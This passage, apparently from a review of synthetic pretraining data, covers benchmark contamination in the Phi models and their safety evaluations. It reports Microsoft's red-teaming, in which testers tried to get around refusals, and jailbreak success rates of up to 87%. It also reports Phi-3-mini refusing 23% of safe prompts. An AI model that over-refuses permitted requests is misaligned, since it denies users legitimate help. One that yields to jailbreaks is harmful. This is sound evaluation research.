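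Pleias also put symbols for high and low confidence into the reasoning traces. In the three larger models, a smaller share of the claims in answers were supported when low-confidence symbols outnumbered high-confidence ones. For the largest model, the share fell from 50% to 41%. In Monad, the smallest, it was 17% either way, so the model had learned to write the symbols, but they didn't indicate whether its claims were supported.

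### Use of SYNTH outside Pleias

Pleias ran all of these tests on its own models. The European Open Source AI Index, in a *Baguettotron* entry last updated in January 2026, confirmed that the training data and model weights were available but found no training code or peer-reviewed paper. Pleias still released far more than Microsoft did for phi-4, and others can train on the same text.

One outside team has trained a model partly on SYNTH. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes training on about 350 billion tokens of filtered educational web text, followed by about 250 billion from SYNTH. The web text was meant to supply knowledge of facts and language, and SYNTH was meant to teach the model to reason with that knowledge. The team also generated about 4 million extra documents in SYNTH's style, showing the generator the five most similar SYNTH examples each time. This shows that others find the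 corpus useful, but it can't confirm that a model does well without web text.

Pleias acknowledges that its seeds strictly limit what its models can know. It also found that leaving out web text meant having to design many ordinary behaviors, including refusal, which a model might otherwise pick up from human writing. Lecture slides titled *synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) cite a 2026 retrospective by Langlais for the related observation that composed corpora miss abilities "tacitly expected" by users. The same slides object that nobody could list everything a model should know. Both points weaken the case for control, because a developer who writes the whole corpus has to anticipate what people will want from the model.

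### Whole books instead of separate passages

An attempt to reproduce a result can also fail because of a choice that seems too minor to report. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the chapters of a generated textbook together makes a difference. They studied mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers continue training on a more selective mixture of data.

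They generated 686,000 textbooks on more than 15,000 disciplines. A model wrote statements about each discipline, and the team used these to search an existing pretraining corpus. They grouped the passages they found by topic, and a model planned a table of contents from the groups. Another model then wrote each section from about ten source excerpts. For feedforward neural networks, a basic type of AI model, the team used 14 statements to find 1,346 documents, which were the basis for 45 books. The books have a median length of about 44,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for Kang and colleagues' textbooks.

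The team then trained five copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens each, changing only the 8% of the mixture reserved for books.

| Text in the book portion | Average over 28 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Whole generated books | 55.90 |
| The same sections as separate documents | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined together | 54.89 |
| Source documents rewritten one at a time | 54.73 |
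| The books originally in the mixture | 54.81 |

Separating the sections removed nearly all of the advantage, although the text was identical. Joining unrelated sections into long documents didn't restore it, so length alone doesn't explain the advantage. The differences are only about one point, and the team trained each version once. Grade-school math accounts for more than a fifth of the gain over separate sections. However, whole books also came first when the team repeated three of the conditions with Meta's Llama 3 8B.

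Book structure probably can't explain why Cosmo-1B trailed phi-1.5, because both models had context windows of only about 2,000 tokens. The experiment does show that two developers could train models on the same generated words and get different results. Tao and colleagues plan to release only a subset of their books, under a research license.

### Code and safety remain untested

The open projects have reproduced the general finding that small models can do well on school-type benchmarks after training on relatively little text, if much of it consists of lessons or exercises. They have not matched phi-1.5's performance with a similar corpus, and they have not tested some of Microsoft's other claims.

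The Phi series began with the claim that generated textbooks and exercises could teach a small model to program. Hugging Face, Pleias, and Tao and colleagues did not test phi-1's method. Hugging Face used human-written code for Cosmo-1B, and Pleias excluded code from SYNTH because adding it would have significantly delayed the release. Tao and colleagues' whole books improved scores on programming tests, but they made up only a small part of the mixture.

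Safety has received even less attention. Microsoft left web crawls out of phi-1.5 to make it safer, but Li and colleagues warn that the model can still generate harmful content. Hugging Face's published comparisons for Cosmo-1B cover knowledge and reasoning, and so do the 28 benchmarks that Tao and colleagues used. Pleias measured whether its models repeat common misconceptions and whether they admit ignorance, which are at least related to honesty. It did not report how often they write toxic text, or whether they are honest or hostile across different situations.

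Pleias used a classifier to rate the safety of the training text. SYNTH scored near the maximum, but so did ordinary Wikipedia text. The high rating may therefore reflect the choice of source more than generating new text from it. Pleias could test the effect on outputs by giving provocative prompts, before post-training, to the three 600-million-parameter models from its controlled comparison, which have the same design and differ only in their pretraining text.

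## Tests for benchmark contamination

Most of the evidence so far about what synthetic text can teach a model comes from benchmark scores. A high score is much weaker evidence if the model was trained on the benchmark's questions, a problem called contamination. Synthetic text makes contamination harder to rule out, because the model that generates it may have learned the questions in its own training and may reproduce them when a developer asks for exercises.

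The Phi models raised suspicions that their training text contained questions copied from a test, or close variants with new names and wording but the same underlying problem. A third suspicion was that the developers may have aimed the training at a test's format by having a generator write huge numbers of similar exercises, without reusing any question. Copying makes a score worthless. Practice with the format is more debatable because it can teach a real skill, but the score may then be a poor guide to how well the model does other tasks.

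*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that programming tests leak into training both directly and through synthetic data. It also describes how developers can overfit to a test without any leaked text, by using the test to choose among versions of a model. This kind of overfitting could have affected phi-1, because Gunasekar and colleagues saved a copy of the model after every 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and kept the best one, but didn't report how they chose it.

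### Why matching words finds only copies

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that occur in both the training text and the test. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3. This works well for copied questions, but it misses a copy in which every thirteenth word has been changed. Exercises that share only a test's format may have no long run of words in common with it, so the search can miss them too.

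Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a model reword test questions until standard contamination checks no longer flagged them. In one problem from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three for breakfast, bakes with four and sells the rest. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three for her morning meal. The numbers and the answer are unchanged, but a search for shared runs of 10 words missed the match.

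Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the reworded tests. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A programming version of Llama of the same size improved from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

These are worst cases. For MMLU, the models trained only on the reworded test, for 16 passes, while a pretraining corpus would have a few reworded questions scattered among billions of other tokens. But that much repetition is not unusual for synthetic text. Phi-4 trained on its synthetic text for nearly 14 passes.

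Yang and colleagues looked for reworded test questions using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each test question, they picked out the most similar training passages and had GPT-4 judge whether any of them was the same question in other words. They found rewordings of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5. They suggest that such contamination may be unintentional. A model used to generate training text can easily have been trained on test questions itself. OpenAI, for example, found a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data. Yang and colleagues also found overlap with between 8% and 18% of HumanEval in two large collections of human-written text and code.

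### phi-1's pruning experiment

phi-1's score on HumanEval had jumped from 29% to 50.6% after fine-tuning on 879,500 exercises written by GPT-3.5. Gunasekar and colleagues knew that this would raise suspicions, and they tested for contamination more thoroughly than most developers did at the time.

"Textbooks Are All You Need" first searched for runs of 13 words shared between its training exercises and the HumanEval benchmark. The search flagged four HumanEval problems, all of them false alarms. In one case, the test problem and the exercise asked for different things but defined the frequency of a number in the same words.

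The search missed much closer matches. In one HumanEval problem, the task is to find the two numbers in a list that are closest to each other, and in one exercise it is to find the two closest holes on a line. Both solutions sort the list and look for the smallest gap between neighbors, and they differ only in the names used. In another pair, both tasks are to compute the sum and product of a list of numbers. GPT-3.5 may have reproduced these problems from HumanEval, but they are so ordinary that it could have generated them independently.

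Gunasekar and colleagues looked for matches like these by comparing embeddings and the structure of the code, ignoring names and comments. They removed the exercises that resembled a HumanEval problem, fine-tuned phi-1 again on the rest, and repeated this with broader definitions of resemblance. They removed 42,500 exercises under the narrowest definition and 354,000, about 40% of the total, under the broadest. They compared the results with those of StarCoder, a much larger model, which they gave a prompt that improved its score.

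| HumanEval problems | Number | phi-1 | phi-1 after pruning | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mildest pruning** | | | | |
| Similar to an exercise | 71 | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| Not similar | 93 | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All | 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |
| **Strictest pruning** | | | | |
| Similar to an exercise | 116 | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| Not similar | 48 | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
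| All | 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Even at the strictest setting, phi-1 scored 45.1% to StarCoder's 41.5%, a difference of six problems out of 164. Gunasekar and colleagues call this a large margin and conclude that contamination does not explain phi-1's performance, but a difference this small could easily be chance.

The same table shows that the original phi-1's entire lead over StarCoder came from problems that resembled its exercises. By the mildest definition, 71 HumanEval problems resembled an exercise, and phi-1 solved 58 of them, while StarCoder solved 41. Of the other 93, phi-1 solved 25 and StarCoder solved 27.

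That doesn't prove that phi-1 had memorized answers. StarCoder also did about twice as well on the similar problems, so these must be easier or more common tasks. When the team removed every exercise that resembled a test problem by the strictest definition, phi-1 still solved 8 more of the similar problems than StarCoder, down from 16 more. Some of that drop may also have come from having fewer exercises to train on, since the strictest definition removed many that had little in common with the test beyond a simple loop.

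The results are consistent with phi-1 having become good at the kind of short function that HumanEval tests, partly by training on close variants. On less familiar problems it was about as good as StarCoder, which is still impressive for a model of its size. But Gunasekar and colleagues pruned only the fine-tuning exercises, not the generated textbooks or filtered code used in pretraining, so the experiment provides no evidence about contamination there.

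For "Textbooks Are All You Need", a separate team with no access to the training exercises also wrote 50 unusual programming problems. One asks for a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares every other entry, drops the small ones and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded the answers without running the code.

| Model | HumanEval | 50 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 51% | 52% |
| phi-1-small (350 million parameters) | 45% | 45% |
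| StarCoder | 34% | 51% |
| phi-1 before the exercises | 29% | 37% |

On the new problems, phi-1's lead over StarCoder shrank to one point, from 17 on HumanEval, and StarCoder overtook phi-1-small. Gunasekar and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's and the ranking as the same as on HumanEval. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 gave partial credit on the new problems and HumanEval doesn't. phi-1's 15-point improvement on the new problems after training on the exercises is more convincing. The new problems were designed to be unlike anything in its training, so the exercises must have taught it something more general than the answers to HumanEval.

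### The dispute over phi-1.5

Li and colleagues released phi-1.5 in September 2023 without a comparable pruning study. Within days, Susan Zhang, who had led work on Meta's OPT models, posted examples on Twitter suggesting that phi-1.5 had been trained on benchmarks. In her examples, the model solved math problems correctly when they were formatted as in the benchmark but made mistakes when the format changed slightly. Critics called on Microsoft to release the training data.

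The same month, Rylan Schaeffer published a satire called *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need*. It presents phi-CTNL (pronounced "fictional"), a million-parameter model trained on fewer than 100,000 tokens, all taken from benchmarks. The model gets perfect scores. The satire shows how little a score means when the training data is unknown, but it isn't evidence about phi-1.5.

Microsoft's researchers disputed the accusation. When Microsoft Research announced phi-2 that December, it acknowledged that public benchmarks might leak into training data and cited the study of phi-1. But that study covered Python exercises, while Susan Zhang's examples were math problems. Phi-1.5 was also trained on 20 billion tokens of new text that the study didn't examine.

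Susan Zhang's examples were reasonable grounds for suspicion, but sensitivity to layout could also explain them. Small models can be very sensitive to it even on tasks that aren't from any benchmark. Gunasekar and colleagues had described this in phi-1, which could write a three-layer neural network but failed when asked for four layers. It usually succeeded at four if the prompt began with a line importing a standard library. A fairer test for memorization keeps the layout the same and changes the questions.

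There is clearer evidence that phi-1.5 was trained on question answering. On its page for the model, Microsoft recommends question-and-answer, chat and code formats because of "the nature of the training data". This isn't necessarily cheating, since people mostly use language models to answer questions. But it makes comparisons with ordinary base models less fair, because those were trained much less on that format. And without the list of phi-1.5's topics, outsiders can't tell how closely the topics matched the subjects of the tests.

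Some of the same researchers later trained openly for a particular benchmark. In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million grade-school math problems with Python solutions. They said they wanted to get small models past 80% on GSM8K, which until then had required a model with 34 billion parameters. Someone who knows how a model was trained can interpret such a score correctly, but nobody outside Microsoft had that information for phi-1.5.

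### New problems for old models

The best outside test of the Phi models came from the data company Scale AI. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K and called the set GSM1k. People wrote all the problems without help from language models, and Scale AI kept them private. In one problem, the solver must find the share price at which Lee would make $24 on six shares bought at $40 each.

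A model could do worse on the new problems because they were harder, so Zhang and colleagues matched them to the old ones in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k picked the odd one out 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems. If anything, the new problems were slightly easier, so the measured drops may be a little too small.

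The table shows some of the models' scores on GSM1k and how far each was below the same model's score on GSM8K. The last column repeats the comparison with a different prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM1k score | Drop from GSM8K (points) | Drop with other prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 27.4% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| phi-2 | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, short context | 74.8% | 4.0 | 0.7 |
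| Phi-3-mini, long context | 74.6% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium, short context | 85.4% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium, long context | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.6% | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.4% | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Phi family was systematically overfit to GSM8K, meaning that its scores on that benchmark overstate its ability. The drops average 3.8 points across the six Phi models with the standard prompt and 2.3 with the other prompt. The evidence is strongest for phi-1.5, which lost 5 points with both prompts. For the Phi-3 models, the size of the drop depends so much on the prompt that no single figure is reliable.

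However, contamination accounts for only a small part of phi-1.5's score. The model solved 27.4% of problems that it could not have seen, more than twice as many as the much larger Llama 2 7B, and phi-2 came within 4 points of Llama 2 70B. So Microsoft's central claim about small models and math largely holds. Overfitting is also not limited to models trained on synthetic text. Llama 3 8B, which Meta did not train in the Phi manner, dropped more than phi-1.5 with the standard prompt.

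Zhang and colleagues also looked for signs of memorization by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfit models, a version of Mistral trained for math partly on synthetic data, did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training passed on the right chains of reasoning without the questions themselves. The Llemma models assigned the text a very high probability but were hardly overfit. Their published training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

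GSM1k's problems are new, so it is good at detecting whether a model was trained on copies or close variants of the original benchmark's questions. But Zhang and colleagues made the new problems as similar to the originals as they could, so the test can't detect training on the format. A model trained on millions of short arithmetic word problems would do well on both benchmarks.

### phi-4 and the November 2024 contests

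Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft report that, for phi-4, they improved their method of removing test questions from the training data and applied it to all the questions they had collected. They considered this crucial because variants of some tests are available on sites such as Hugging Face, and because the questions in MMLU and similar benchmarks often came from the web originally.

Abdin and colleagues also tested phi-4 on the AMC-10 and AMC-12, math contests that more than 150,000 American students enter each year. The November 2024 contests took place after Microsoft had collected all of phi-4's training data, and they ran the test only after making every decision about how to train the final model. They averaged the scores from 100 attempts at each of four contest papers. phi-4 beat models of its own size and some much larger ones. QwQ, an Alibaba model that reasons at length before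 answering, averaged 124.5 points out of 150, but they put it in a different class because it costs about ten times as much to run.

Phi-4's results on the new AMC papers are strong evidence that it didn't get its high MATH score by memorizing answers. The papers did not exist when it was trained, so its success can't come from having seen the questions or close variants of them. The timing also rules out choosing the model by its AMC score. But the contests test only math, and the new papers resemble earlier ones that are widely available, so a high score could reflect practice at contest problems rather than general mathematical ability.

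phi-4's other scores vary a great deal:

| Test | phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1 | 42.9 | 50.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.4 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| LiveBench (regularly updated questions) | 47.6 | 46.6 | 57.6 |
| PhiBench (Microsoft's internal test) | 56.2 | 49.8 | 72.4 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 63.0 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

phi-4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA and MATH, but trailed it by 10 points on LiveBench and 22 on IFEval. LiveBench replaces its questions to limit contamination, so one might read the first gap as a sign that phi-4 had seen the older tests. That would be too hasty. LiveBench also covers instruction following, at which phi-4 is weak for reasons that have nothing to do with leaked questions. GPQA is an awkward case for the contamination theory too, since experts wrote its questions so that they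 would not appear on the web.

The PhiBench result is harder to dismiss, because Abdin and colleagues wrote most of the benchmark's prompts and relied on it while improving phi-4, which should have favored their model. Phi-4 still trailed GPT-4o by 16 points. The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that Microsoft built the corpus around questions and reasoning, so phi-4 became very good at exams but not equally good at everything else. Its poor recall on SimpleQA fits this explanation. In 2025, users made similar complaints about gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI.

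### Practice that carries over and practice that doesn't

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate practice with a test's format from more general skill. The researchers studied Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They compared 1% of its pretraining text and all of its fine-tuning data with several benchmarks, and had a model judge the most similar passages. They found an equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 77.5% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked. Their definition of an equivalent is generous and includes passages that cover only part of a problem. But about half of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data.

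They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of the murder mysteries in the MuSR reasoning test, with solutions from a stronger model. Its score rose from 66% to about 86% on those mysteries, and by just as much on the other half, which it had never been trained on in any form. Its score on another set of detective puzzles barely changed. The model had learned to solve MuSR mysteries in particular, and testing it on new ones would not have shown how narrow that skill was.

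In programming, by contrast, training on variants of half of the MBPP problems raised the score on the unseen half from 46.4% to 53.6%, and on HumanEval, a separate test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues were surprised, and suggest that the variants were rich enough to require some generalization. Training on exact copies lowered the HumanEval score to 49.2%. The gains from variants make it more plausible that phi-1's exercises taught real programming skill, even where they resembled the test.

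These experiments used high concentrations of contaminated data, so the team also tested a more realistic amount. They replaced 5% of 10,000 ordinary training examples with variants of MuSR mysteries. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on the mysteries whose variants it had seen and 54.4% on the others, compared with 50.0% after training on clean examples. Qwen 3 improved only on the mysteries whose variants it had seen. Small amounts of contamination can therefore raise scores considerably on the questions they cover, but it is less certain that they help with the rest of the test.

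Spiesberger and colleagues expect close variants to be more common in corpora with more synthetic text, because rewriting existing material is now a standard way to produce such text. Others could check this by running the same search on Cosmopedia or SYNTH, though not on the Phi corpora. The search would also help developers, who may not know what a corpus contains even if they wrote the prompts for it. Gunasekar and colleagues controlled how GPT-3.5 produced all 879,500 of phi-1's exercises, but they had to search the finished text to find out how many resembled HumanEval.

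## Measurements of toxicity, bias and resistance to misuse

Microsoft left web crawls out of phi-1.5's training data partly for safety. On the model's download page, *phi-1_5*, the company writes that leaving them out "prevents direct exposure to potentially harmful online content" and makes the model safer without post-training. Phi-1.5 could still have been exposed to such content indirectly, because the model that generated its synthetic training text had almost certainly learned from web text, and Microsoft put samples of web text into that model's prompts.

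Li and colleagues support the safety claim with a score computed from the model's probabilities, 86 prompts whose answers they graded by hand, and a sample completion.

### How the ToxiGen score works

The score compares the probabilities a model assigns to harmful and harmless sentences about 13 groups of people, so the model doesn't have to write anything. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) introduced the method. It used 6,541 sentences from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements that GPT-3 wrote about groups such as Muslims, women and people with disabilities. Human raters had scored each sentence from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very harmful). Most of the harmful sentences are insinuations rather than open abuse.

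For each sentence, Hosseini and colleagues compute the model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. A perplexity of 30 means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. They divide the perplexity by the sentence's harm rating, then compare every harmful sentence with every benign one:

$$S = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F\!\left(\frac{X_i}{t_i},\frac{Y_j}{t_j}\right)$$

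$X_i$ is the perplexity of one of the $n$ harmful sentences, $Y_j$ is the perplexity of one of the $m$ benign sentences, and $t_i$ and $t_j$ are their ratings. $F$ is 1 if its first argument is larger than its second, 0 if it is smaller and 1/2 if they are equal. A score of 1 means the harmful sentence had the higher scaled perplexity in every pair.

Dividing perplexity by the rating makes the test much stricter than it looks. Suppose a harmful sentence has a perplexity of 40 and a rating of 4, and a benign one has a perplexity of 30 and a rating of 2. The harmful sentence is less probable under the model, but the scaled values are 10 and 15, so the pair counts against the model. Harmful sentences are rated 4 or 5 and benign ones 3 or less, so a model that gave every sentence the same perplexity would score 0, the worst possible result. A model that gave widely varying perplexities at random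 would score close to 0.5.

This quirk affected the GPT-2 models, which gave the harmful sentences slightly lower probabilities on average than the benign ones but scored only between 0.21 and 0.42 for individual groups. All 24 models in the study scored below 0.5 for every group.

It also complicates comparing phi-1.5 with web-trained models. If short remarks about ethnic groups are unlike anything in a model's textbooks, its perplexities for them may be erratic, and that alone could bring its score closer to 0.5. Hosseini and colleagues say the score is meaningful only if the model is reasonably likely to generate the test sentences, and they checked this for their models. Li and colleagues don't report such a check for phi-1.5.

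### A ranking that follows size as well as web text

Microsoft Research published a chart of ToxiGen safety scores when it released phi-2. phi-1.5 scored highest and phi-2 second for all 13 groups, and Llama-7B came last. phi-2's corpus included filtered web pages, while phi-1.5's had almost no web text, so the order is consistent with web text making a model more hostile.

But the models also rank in order of size, with the smallest, phi-1.5, scoring highest. Hosseini and colleagues found that the average score fell as models grew in most of the families they tested. Among the GPT-2 models, it fell from about 0.30 for the smallest to 0.28 for the largest. Ai2's *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), which studied what models write in response to excerpts from web pages, likewise found that larger base models in the same family wrote more toxic text, up to a certain size. The decline within GPT-2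 is slight, so size may explain only part of Microsoft's ranking.

Microsoft Research also claimed that phi-2 was less toxic and biased than open models that had undergone alignment (post-training for acceptable behavior). The chart doesn't support that claim, because it compares phi-2 with Llama-7B, which Meta released as a base model, without that post-training.

### The 86 prompts

For their second test, Li and colleagues wrote 86 prompts meant to provoke toxic or biased answers, and graded each response as a pass, a fail or a failure to understand.

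| Model | Pass | Fail | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 47 | 34 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | under 20 | 54 | 13 |
| Falcon-7B | under 20 | 50 | 17 |

The counts for phi-1.5 add up to 85, so one prompt is missing, which makes no practical difference. phi-1.5 failed 40% of the prompts, Llama 2 63% and Falcon 58%. The gap is wider when counting only the prompts that each model understood, with failure rates of 42% for phi-1.5, 74% for Llama 2 and 72% for Falcon. These differences are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. None of the three models had gone through post-training, so this is a better test of the effect of pretraining text than most later ones.

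However, phi-1.5's developers wrote the prompts and graded the answers themselves, and they don't describe hiding which model wrote each answer. Hiding the names might not have helped much, since phi-1.5 tends to write like a textbook and a grader could easily recognize it. A calm, explanatory tone could also lead a grader to pass an answer with a prejudiced premise. Llama 2 and Falcon were more than five times as large as phi-1.5 and had much less training in answering questions.

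phi-1.5-web-only, the web-trained model of the same design, would have been a much better comparison, but Li and colleagues give no hand-graded results for it. If it had also failed about 34 prompts, then filtering or small size could explain phi-1.5's advantage without any help from synthetic text.

The example about a newly self-aware AI has similar problems. Li and colleagues contrast Falcon's completion, which is about killing humans, with phi-1.5's, which is about understanding them. But they also print a completion from Llama 2, which they count among the models trained on standard web data, where the AI would try to figure out "what the hell I was". This completion is coarse but harmless, so the contrast is partly between Falcon and the other two models.

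phi-1.5's completion is the most considered of the three. The AI remembers following an order that seemed harmless and later learning that it had caused a great deal of harm, and the text even ends with a summary. This shows how strongly the textbook style affects what phi-1.5 writes when nothing in the prompt calls for another style. It doesn't show what the model would write if a prompt began in the style of an abusive forum post, and a textbook style could lower the measured rate of toxic output without removing the ability to produce it.

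### Microsoft's "break-fix" work on Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how Microsoft made the Phi-3 models safer after pretraining, using a five-stage "break-fix" cycle. A team assembled examples of safe responses, including some that GPT-4 had rewritten, and trained the model on them together with ordinary post-training data. The team then ran safety benchmarks and gave the most promising versions to a separate red team, which tried to provoke harmful output. The failures the red team found guided the next round of training data.

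The red team acted both as ordinary users who ask for harmful content and as somewhat more skilled users who try to get around refusals, in single requests and longer conversations. Microsoft found that harmful responses to the red team's prompts fell by 75% on average after several rounds, a large effect from post-training alone. The effect may be smaller on new prompts, because the red team's findings had shaped the training data.

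Microsoft also tested phi-2, which had no safety post-training. In most of these tests, GPT-4 simulated a hostile user over several turns and graded the replies. The refusal rates come from XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which sound dangerous.

| Measure | phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused unsafe prompts | 1.5% | 4.0% | 75.0% | 81.5% |
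| Refused safe prompts | 0.4% | 0.8% | 23.2% | 2.4% |
| Generated harmful content | 2.9% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Gave harmful summaries of harmful text | 14.4% | 22.3% | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| Gave way to jailbreaks | 15.0% | 15.6% | 12.3% | 13.0% |
| Supplied protected third-party content | 24.0% | 56.2% | 24.0% | 37.3% |

phi-2 refused just 3 of the 200 unsafe prompts. A corpus without harmful text doesn't teach a model to refuse, unless the developers also add examples of refusal, as Pleias did for questions that its models should not answer. phi-2's rate of harmful content was no lower than Mistral's, although phi-2 had trained on many generated textbooks. It was also the worst of the seven models Microsoft tested at keeping to information supplied in the prompt, so some of its harmless replies may have been harmless only because it lost track of the request.

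Phi-2 supplied protected content, such as articles and songs, less than half as often as Mistral. This looks more like an effect of leaving such material out of the training data, since a model can't reproduce a text it never learned. But Phi-3-mini had the same rate as phi-2 after training on far more web text, so small size or careful filtering could explain the result.

Leaving harmful text out of the training data doesn't prevent a model from summarizing harmful text that a user supplies. Better textbooks wouldn't change this, because summarizing requires only general reading and writing skills. phi-2 summarized harmful text about five times as often as it generated harmful content of its own.

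Phi-3's need for post-training is weak evidence about phi-1.5's almost entirely synthetic corpus, because web text probably made up most of Phi-3's training data. But Microsoft kept using safety post-training after it returned to more synthetic text. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a red team that repeatedly examined the model during post-training. Microsoft still added dedicated safety data to a later model that accepts images as well as text. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) reports unsafe output rates of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images.

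Microsoft's continued use of safety post-training is good evidence that it did not consider synthetic pretraining text sufficient. It doesn't show that the text was useless, because a careful developer would probably keep post-training even if the text helped. A safer base model might, for example, need less post-training and so refuse fewer harmless requests. That would be a real benefit for Phi-3-mini, which refused 58 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 6 for Llama 3. Microsoft hasn't reported testing this.

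### Outside tests of bias

Outside researchers have mostly tested Phi models for bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenarios. A scenario might mention an older and a younger job applicant and ask which one was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined.

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) chose phi-2 for *BiasGRPO*, a study of post-training, because the model had received none. Before their training, it answered 27.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly, less than the 33% expected from guessing among three options. It got 41.0% right on gender, 18.9% on race and 19.3% on religion. These scores reflect how often phi-2 drew an unsupported conclusion, but not how often that conclusion matched a stereotype.

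Reddy and colleagues also had phi-2 continue the opening words of web pages and Wikipedia articles, and used a classifier to rate the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. The average score was low for the web pages, at 0.028. For the Wikipedia articles, it varied by subject, from 0.006 for gender to 0.070 for religion.

In one of their examples, phi-2 continued a prompt written like an online comment, "We have a jihadist in the WH", by adding that the White House was now a jihadist training camp. After the most effective of the three kinds of post-training they compared, it changed the subject to a friend who had served in the Army. That training also reduced average toxicity on the web pages by about 30%, to 0.020, but accuracy on the ambiguous questions rose only to 31.2%.

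Later Phi models do much better on BBQ. Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, tested nine small assistants from four families. All nine had bias scores within 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. But a model that picked people at random would also score close to zero, because the score depends on whether a model's answers favor stereotypes over their opposites.

Manduru and Domeniconi therefore also checked whether the models answered correctly, admitted uncertainty when they should have, and avoided favoring one answer position. Only Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4-mini passed every stage. The Qwen models had bias scores near zero, but their F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only about 16% on the ambiguous questions, compared with over 90% for Phi-3.5-mini.

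This is the best outside result for the Phi family on bias, and post-training probably explains much of it. phi-2, which had no post-training, did worse than guessing on the same kind of question, while two later models with extensive post-training did very well. The later models were also larger and had trained on more text of other kinds, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

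Even the best bias scores vary with the wording of the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports phi-4's results on BBQ with 22 combinations of prompt wording. On a scale from −1 to 1, its score for nationality ranged from 0.002 to 0.066 when the text settled the question, and its score for age ranged from 0.050 to 0.178 when the text did not. A developer could report either end of such a range by changing only the prompt wording.

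### Requests for harmful help

In the largest outside study of misuse, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested 59 small assistants. They asked each one 70 harmful questions, first directly and then through 11 kinds of jailbreak, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals. A classifier judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Model | Harmful replies to direct requests | Average, direct requests and jailbreaks | Most effective jailbreak |
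|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, short context | 14.3% | 33.0% | 87.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.0% | 36.1% | 82.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14.3% | 27.5% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 39.3% | 88.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 14.3% | 43.2% | 80.0% |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 71.4% | 58.5% | 82.9% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 44.3% | 52.8% | 74.3% |

The Phi models were among the more resistant, and Phi-4-mini had the lowest average in this table. But Qwen 2.5 matched two of them on direct requests, and the most effective jailbreak worked on Phi-3-mini for 61 of the 70 questions.

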